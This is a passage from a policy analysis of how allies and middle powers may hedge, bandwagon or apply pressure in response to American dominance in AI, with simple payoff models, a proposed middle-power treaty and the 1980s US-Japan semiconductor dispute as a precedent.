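Suppose access to American AI is worth 20 to an ally if the leader keeps delivering and nothing if it stops. Let r be the chance that it stops. If there is a 60% chance of a power shift, and the leader would break its word in half of the cases where one occurs, r is 30%. The ally has three choices:

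- It can rely on the leader completely, which is worth 20 − 20r.
- It can pay 2 for a fallback that would be worth 10 after a cut-off. Hedging in this way is worth 18 − 10r.
- It can leave and build a system with other allies, which is worth 12 whatever the leader does.

| Case | Relies on the leader | Hedges | Breaks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | r below 20% | r from 20% to 60% | r above 60% |
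| Keeping the fallback costs 5 instead of 2 | r below 40% | Never | r above 40% |
| Other allies won't join, so leaving is worth only 4 | r below 20% | r above 20% | Never |

The middle row is relevant to Washington's attempts to make partners choose. If the leader penalises allies for keeping a fallback, an ally that trusts the leader fairly well, putting r at 30%, stops hedging and relies on it completely. But a less trusting ally that puts r at 50%, and would otherwise have hedged, now leaves. The leader can avoid losing such allies by making departure unattractive as well, for instance by keeping them from organising a joint project.

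The last row may best describe the present situation. An ally without partners hedges even if it is sure the leader will cut it off, because a modest fallback is better than an expensive project of its own. Continued hedging is therefore poor evidence that an ally still trusts Washington.

In the next table, predictions marked "model" follow from Powell's condition for bargaining failure. The rest are inferences from the example above, or from what earlier examples left out, and deserve less confidence.

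| Condition | Predicted response | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large shift will soon destroy the ally's own option | Breaks away at least partly, unless the leader pays enough in advance | Model | Several such allies settle for vague promises |
| The ally's option is strong and will last | Stays and keeps bargaining | Model | Such an ally pays heavily to leave early |
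| The ally has little to fall back on | Sides with the leader on modest terms | Model; Walt also expects weak states to do this | The weakest allies spend most on alternatives for their size |
| The leader's promises become less credible | Spends more on alternatives | Inference | Budgets stay flat for two years after a cut-off |
| The shift will come before an alternative is ready | Bandwagons, or uses what it has now to demand better terms | Inference | Governments that expect the fastest progress choose the slowest projects |
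| The leader penalises alternatives | Some allies become more loyal and others leave | Inference | Allies hedge as much as before |
| Other allies commit money | Moves from a separate fallback to a joint project | Inference | A well-funded project attracts no new members |

Korolev argues in *When Hedging Fails* that small states can easily hedge between great powers while nobody knows how the rivalry will develop, but that they need reliable protection and careful leaders as it intensifies. Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych lacked these and suffered serious harm, whereas Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines kept hedging. Korolev chose the five cases partly for their outcomes and presents them as a first check of the theory. The five states also had a dangerous neighbour, and most allies don't see the United States that way.

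Leicht (*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, 2025) expects the great powers' strategies to determine how much choice other countries have. If Washington and Beijing both restrict their best models to trusted partners, middle powers have to choose a patron and show that they are hard to replace and able to keep secrets. If both mainly want to sell AI, a country with something to trade can deal with both. Middle powers have the hardest choice if the United States restricts its models while China sells freely, because they must then decide whether access to the most advanced models is worth accepting American terms.

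### Speeches, money and contracts

At Davos in January 2026, Carney said that the old international order had ruptured and called on middle powers to act together. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the giant cloud companies. The June cut-off made the speech look prescient. In September, *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) linked Carney's visit to Europe to the search for a way to avoid depending on the United States.

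Speeches and visits take little effort, however, so they are weak evidence that Canada has changed course. New spending on a shared system would be better evidence. Canada's C$2 billion commitment to domestic AI computing doesn't count, because it was made in 2024, before the speech and the cut-off.

Silence isn't good evidence of loyalty either. Kuik points out that governments almost never call their policy hedging, because that would signal distrust to the other side and create the risk they want to avoid. A country that says little may therefore be hedging more than one that complains.

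Japan may be hedging. Its government has backed the Noetra project while remaining one of Washington's closest partners in Pax Silica. Modern Diplomacy's *Are Japan and Southeast Asia Building a Third Option?* (2026) also describes "joint hedging" by Japan and its southern neighbours as American security commitments lose credibility. However, Noetra depends on Nvidia processors, so it protects Japan against losing access to American models but not to American chips.

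South Korea has gone further with models. Its government supports several competing groups of domestic developers, and four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable systems, according to science ministry figures cited by Brookings. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as delaying commitments, aligning selectively and mediating between rival approaches to AI regulation. These countries are hedging over rules, which is easier than hedging over suppliers. South Korea's domestic models are stronger evidence of hedging, although the government might have funded them anyway to help the country's electronics industry.

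Europe's funding for AI has fallen short of its leaders' promises. In February 2025 the European Union announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, with a target of €20 billion for AI gigafactories. The tender that opened on 30 July 2026, nearly seven weeks after the cut-off, offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven sites, roughly half of it from the EU. It aims to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. Brookings concludes that the public commitment has fallen.

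This fits poorly with the prediction that less credible promises lead to more spending, but doesn't yet refute it, because public budgets rarely change within seven weeks. If the next EU and national budgets don't increase funding for alternatives, the prediction will look wrong, at least for Europe.

Mistral, Europe's main private alternative to American models, also depends on American firms. It uses Nvidia hardware and relies increasingly on Microsoft for financing and customers, according to Brookings. If Washington pressured those companies, Europe might lose part of its fallback at the same time as its access to American models.

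Middle powers still run most of these projects separately. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that they would gain more influence by combining their strengths in small partnerships than by pursuing full independence. This fits the last row of the hedging example. While few others are committing money to a joint system, each government has good reason to buy a modest fallback and stay close to Washington.

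The Gulf states have the clearest contracts. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate programme. According to Chatham House, the UAE gave up the aim of full technological independence and used its money, energy and location to obtain advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network. Chatham House calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". This is bandwagoning for profit, and the UAE bargained hard over its share.

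But the UAE has kept some alternatives. G42, its leading AI company, has an agreement with Mistral that covers everything from training models to deploying them, according to Scenarica's *The Third Pole*. *The Hedgers* (2026) counts the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar among eight important hedging states. The UAE can be both bandwagoning and hedging, since a country can rely mostly on one partner and still keep others. The relative size of its contracts would show which description fits better, and the American contract appears to be much larger than Mistral's.

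Kazakhstan has tried to join both camps. Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026) reports that the country's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and three weeks later was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Kazakh officials also report a record $2.8 billion of direct investment from China in 2025, though not all for AI.

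The State Department said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. If Washington carries out that threat, Kazakhstan's case will test the prediction about penalties. Kazakhstan is an unusual case because its minerals and cheap electricity give both sides a reason to be lenient. It also has no American security guarantee to lose, so it risks far less than Japan would by doing the same.

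So far, the countries with the most to lose from American displeasure have stayed closest to Washington, as the theory predicts. But habit and inattention would produce much the same behaviour. Haacke and Ciorciari discuss "underbalancing", Schweller's later term for a state's failure to recognise a danger or respond adequately to it. European governments may be spending little because they have judged a cut-off unlikely, because none wants to pay for a system that others will share, or, as Leicht suspects, because they haven't understood how fast AI is moving.

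These explanations imply different behaviour. Better information should change the behaviour of an inattentive government, but not of one that has already weighed the risk. A government that is waiting for others to pay should contribute once enough of them do. Domestic politics will make the explanations harder to tell apart. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, finds that international conditions largely explain when states start or stop hedging, while domestic factors explain the form it takes. A government may therefore call an industrial subsidy "AI sovereignty" because it needs factory jobs, without having thought much about the United States.

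### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers what bandwagoning would mean if AI gave one state a decisive advantage. It assumes that access to AI will outweigh every other source of power, and that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Under these assumptions, middle powers have little chance of winning the race or of stopping it alone. One remaining strategy, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to side with a superpower and hope that it wins and then respects their sovereignty.

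Bandwagoning can succeed for a middle power only if its patron develops superintelligence before its rival, keeps control of the system, and avoids a devastating war with rivals who fear defeat. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the patron ignored its borders or interfered in its government.

The risks of war and loss of control are a weaker argument against the wager than they seem, because they would harm an ally even if it stayed neutral. They are mainly a reason to want a slower race. An ally should judge the wager by what its own support would change.

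Suppose a middle power's payoff would be 100 if the United States won and treated it well, 10 if the United States won and treated it badly, and zero if China won. Without the middle power's support, the United States has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of treating the middle power well, which gives the middle power an expected payoff of 27.5. If its support raised those chances to 52% and 60%, its expected payoff would rise to 33.3, so it could give up as much as 5.8 to side with the United States. If there were also a 50% chance that war or loss of control would ruin everyone whatever the middle power did, it could give up only 2.9.

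Most of the gain depends on the United States treating supporters better than other countries. Without that, the same support would be worth only 1.1. An ally that can't affect the race is therefore relying almost entirely on gratitude, which nobody can enforce. But if an ally's chip equipment or memory raised the American chance of winning from 50% to 60%, its support would be worth 5.5 even without gratitude.

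The wager can therefore be rational for an ally whose help could decide the race and that clearly prefers an American victory to a Chinese one. But such an ally is also in a good position to ask for more. In an essay for Forethought that imagines the United States producing 99% of world output, Davidson likewise advises middle powers to help Washington in return for limits on what American superintelligence could do to them. Since nobody can yet guarantee those limits, the ally should also ask for benefits up front and keep whatever fallback it can.

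Bandwagoning is resignation when a government treats the outcome as settled and asks for nothing, although the leader still needs its factories, sites or support. The government then accepts the position of a vassal years before it has to. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies based in a superpower automate large parts of their economies, so they can't wait until the race is nearly over to bargain. But if AI progress stalls before AI can automate its own research, the paper's argument for a single winner no longer holds. A government that had already traded its leverage for protection would then have given it up in expectation of an American supremacy that didn't come about.

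Some countries have little to offer. Siding with the United States may still be their best choice if they give up nothing to do so. But they have no reason to close a domestic project or promise not to join one with other countries, because these concessions would give the United States no more reason to treat them well afterwards.

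## When do allies try to slow or constrain the leader?

An ally that hedges or bandwagons takes the leader's rise as given, but it could also try to change that rise. Preventive pressure is non-military action taken now to slow, limit or put conditions on the rise, such as refusing to sell the leader machines or demanding inspections of its AI systems. An ally that uses a chokepoint to bargain for access hopes it never has to carry out its threat, but it may have to if it wants to slow the leader.

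### When pressure is worth its cost

In an earlier example, the ally's share fell from 35 a year to 25 as the leader learned to do without it. If that fall is due next year and the ally stops its supplies for a year now, it would make 20 this year instead of 35, a loss of 15. If the halt sets the leader back by one year, the ally keeps its extra 10 for one more year, which is worth only 9 today at a discount factor of 0.9. If it sets the leader back by two years, the ally gains 17.1 and comes out slightly ahead. But if the leader already has a year's stock, the halt doesn't delay it, and the ally still loses 15.

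Pressure is therefore rational only if it changes the power shift, harms the ally less than the loss it prevents would, and comes before the leader can replace what the ally withholds. If the halt has only a 50% chance of working, the delay must last at least four years for the halt to be worthwhile.

Even then, both sides usually do better if the leader pays the ally to keep supplying. The halt with a two-year delay leaves the ally only 2.1 better off and the leader about 32 worse off, so a small extra payment this year would be better for both. We should therefore expect allies to apply real pressure rarely, mainly when the leader can't pay enough in advance or when the allies object to the technology itself. A government that expects superintelligence to escape human control can't be bought off with a larger share, because the disaster would harm it too.

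### Why each ally would rather someone else acted

A delay helps every ally that sells to the leader, but only the ally that stops selling bears the cost. Suppose any one of three such allies could cause the two-year delay alone. Each would rather keep the full 17.1 while another stops selling than stop selling itself and keep 2.1.

Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. A single ally in this position would act. If three decide separately, and none has reason to expect a particular one to act, the standard solution gives each only a 6% chance of acting and about an 18% chance that at least one does. If an ally lost 25 by imposing the halt, instead of 15, none would act alone, although the delay would be worth 51 to the three together.

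Carney said in his Davos speech that middle powers negotiating one at a time with a dominant state "compete with each other to be the most accommodating", as quoted by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

### The instruments and their record

As of late 2026, no allied government appears to have tried to slow American AI in this way. Some have restricted American AI firms or their data centres, but for other reasons.

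**Export licences** come closest to meeting the conditions, because they affect the supply of computing power. The Netherlands already requires licences to export its most advanced chip-making machines outside the European Union, so it could block a shipment to an American factory without passing a new law. So far neither the Netherlands nor Japan has used its export controls against the United States over AI.

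**Market regulation** can put conditions on the leader's firms. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over privacy. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026. But the Act also applies to European developers, and a company can keep a model out of Europe while using it at home. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

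**The Anti-Coercion Instrument** lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. It is a poor fit for AI because it applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member change a policy. The June cut-off hurt European users but came with no demands on their governments. The procedure can also take many months, whereas the cut-off lasted nineteen days. The EU has not used the instrument against the United States over AI. French President Emmanuel Macron called for its use when President Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland in January 2026, but Trump dropped the threat before the EU acted.

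**Refusing sites for data centres** would slow the leader only if it had nowhere else to build, and the Gulf states are eager to host them. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have all restricted new data centres, mostly to protect their electricity grids or save land. The restrictions affected American cloud companies, but the governments weren't trying to hold back American AI.

Davidson's essay for Forethought suggests that allies start with smaller demands. They could ask to see the specifications of powerful AI systems used by the American government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. If the United States were on course to dominate everyone, Davidson suggests they demand a pause or slowdown. But Washington might refuse, since pausing would mean giving up a lot if the risk of losing control is low.

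### A treaty among middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a companion to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, proposes much stronger pressure, with middle powers acting together to prevent any state from building superintelligence. No treaty for this exists yet.

The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people, so they would need India to join, or several countries the size of Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. A coalition could also reach both thresholds without the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, but it would then control few of the supplies that matter most.

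Under the middle-power proposal, members would accept inspections and limits on AI development. It recommends rules like those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute wants the United States and China to lead such an agreement, whereas the middle-power proposal assumes that neither will cooperate at first.

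Members would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued more dangerous research outside the agreed rules, they would move to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

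The treaty would set the penalty for each breach in advance, so all members would act at once and nobody would have to volunteer. Its high threshold for taking effect also means that early members would not have to confront a superpower before they had enough weight. As more countries joined, those staying out would lose more. Eventually, each superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone.

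The plan depends on countries joining early. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous losses for a chance at decisive advantage. Even complete isolation might then fail, by the proposal's own account. Superpowers could probably also replace much of the foreign equipment they need within several years.

Washington could offer members separate deals to leave, or punish them one at a time. The first version of the proposal didn't address this, though its drafters have since suggested heavy penalties for defectors. They also think governments would hold out only if deeply convinced of the danger. The threat of self-defence is even harder to believe, since some likely members rely on the United States for their defence.

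MIRI argues that a partial coalition can still deter others if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. This argument is stronger for a coalition that includes the United States, because American firms design most of the leading processors and run the largest clouds.

An ally that restricted American AI services would also give up some of the access that most allies are trying to secure. A government that expects extinction without the treaty might accept that loss, but one that mainly worries about its share of the gains would be sacrificing what it wanted to protect in order to apply pressure.

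### The United States and Japanese chips

In the 1980s the United States put pressure on Japan, a rising ally that it protected. In the present case, the protected allies would be pressing their protector. Between 1978 and 1986 the American share of the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, fell from 70% to 20%, according to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996). Japan's share rose from under 30% to about 75%.

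The United States was cautious at first. In the 1982 talks, its negotiators weren't allowed even to hint at retaliation, because other officials feared damage to the wider relationship. One of those negotiators, Clyde Prestowitz, thought the resulting accord was mainly a "monument to clever drafting", according to a longer version of Irwin's study.

In 1985 chip prices collapsed, and American manufacturers lost more money than ever before. They filed formal complaints accusing Japan of dumping, or selling chips at unfairly low prices, and of keeping foreign chips out of its own market. The Commerce Department took the unusual step of opening a dumping case itself.

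To avoid penalties, Japan signed an agreement in September 1986 promising to stop dumping chips in the United States and elsewhere. In a secret letter, it also acknowledged that the American industry expected to win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and said this was achievable.

The Japanese trade ministry, MITI, could urge companies to cut exports and buy foreign chips, but it had no legal power to make them. When the companies were slow to comply, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports in April 1987. Some reports said MITI was secretly pleased, because the tariffs showed Japanese firms that they should follow its instructions.

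The market-share target eventually seemed to work. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, a critical account, says the foreign share rose only from about 9% in 1986 to 14% in 1991. A new agreement that year extended the deadline to the end of 1992 but said the target was not a guarantee. To almost everyone's surprise, the share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. Irwin thinks pressure from MITI and a larger American presence in Japan probably caused the increase.

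The rules against dumping had much worse results for the United States. To raise prices, MITI got Japanese firms to make and export fewer chips, which reportedly earned them $1.2 billion in profits on one type of DRAM in 1988 alone. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin 1994) concludes that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese firms made about 90% of the memory chips, and the floor didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than foreign rivals. The Heritage Foundation puts the price increase for American computer makers at 30–40%.

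IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other computer makers organised against the rules, which the 1991 agreement dropped. The rules on sales to other countries had already ended in 1988, after the European Community won a complaint under world trade law.

Supporters of the 1986 agreement credit it with the later recovery of the American chip industry. Irwin argues instead that American firms recovered because they moved from memory into microprocessors and other specialised chips. The two firms that stayed in DRAM, Texas Instruments and Micron, did benefit from the agreement. But the higher prices it brought also encouraged South Korean firms to enter the market, and South Korea's memory industry is now one of the chokepoints in AI.

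Allies should be careful about taking encouragement from this, because the United States had to impose tariffs to get its way even though Japan needed its market and military protection. Neither the Netherlands nor South Korea has comparable leverage over Washington. The side effects are more likely to recur, because they came from ordinary commercial interests. If an ally restricted American AI, its banks and manufacturers might oppose the policy, as American computer makers did.

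The case does offer one useful idea, which is to set measurable terms. Anyone could check whether foreign firms had reached 20% of the market, whereas "market access" had meant little in the earlier accords. An ally that wanted conditions on the leader's rise could ask for a fixed share of new computing capacity instead of "fair access".

### Balancing or ordinary bargaining?

In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) argued that major powers had already begun soft balancing, using international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay, frustrate and undermine American plans without challenging the United States militarily. Pape thought they were reacting to the Bush administration's claim that it could attack countries that posed no observable threat. He thought soft balancing might prepare the way for military balancing if such American policies continued.

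In the same issue of *International Security*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* that "soft balancing" is a grander name for ordinary disputes. Governments also obstruct Washington because they want to make money, worry about their own region, disagree with a policy or need votes. An action counts as balancing only if the state wouldn't have taken it had the United States been less powerful.

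Brooks and Wohlforth examined four prominent examples of supposed balancing, including the opposition to the Iraq war, and found no sign of it in any of them. France had prepared to take part in the war and held staff talks about contributing some 15,000 troops. After deciding not to join, it offered to do no more than state its disapproval if Washington didn't seek a second UN resolution. Washington sought one anyway, mostly because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed it for domestic political reasons. France publicly fought the resolution only after that.

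Brooks and Wohlforth also point out that a state may build up its strength to gain a say in joint decisions. Such a buildup wouldn't necessarily stop when American power declined. Their account has held up better than Pape's warning, since no military coalition of American allies has formed against the United States, although his warning was conditional on American behaviour.

Most allied policy on AI also looks like bargaining or regulation. The EU would probably regulate powerful models even if the best ones were French. The proposed middle-power treaty is closer to balancing, because its penalties increase as a country approaches overwhelming power, but it is aimed at China as well as the United States. We could test whether other measures are balancing by seeing whether allies relax them when the American lead shrinks.

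Washington may react more harshly to balancing than to bargaining, so a government that wants better access should avoid presenting its demands as a campaign to contain the United States.

### How pressure backfires

Even a joint AI project might lead Washington to retaliate. Besides security relationships, Brookings mentions licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter rules for customers of American cloud services, and tariffs on national security grounds under Section 232. Open pressure from allies would give Washington a stronger reason to use all of these. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung also doubts that the United States would tolerate arrangements that shut it out of Europe or helped countries aligned with China. It mentions Trump's outburst after Carney and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, visited Beijing.

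Retaliation can change whether a halt is worthwhile for the ally. If the leader's response reduces what the ally makes during the halt from 20 to 10, the ally loses 25 instead of 15. A two-year delay is then no longer enough to make up for the loss, and the ally would need one of at least four years.

Japan and South Korea could also lose some of their military protection, or become less sure of it. If pressure slowed only the United States, China would benefit. A closer race gives allies more bargaining power, but it also makes China, the country they fear, more likely to win. The middle-power treaty would avoid this only if it slowed both countries.

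Pressure can also make the power shift happen sooner. Suppose the leader was going to replace the ally's supply in six years, but a halt prompts it to do so in four. The ally then loses 10 a year for two more years, a loss worth about 12 today, on top of the 15 it gave up during the halt. A public threat alone might have much the same effect.

Allies whose supplies would take many years to replace could delay the leader the longest, but they have the least reason to act soon. An ally whose supply is about to become replaceable has a stronger motive to act, though by then it can probably delay the leader only briefly.
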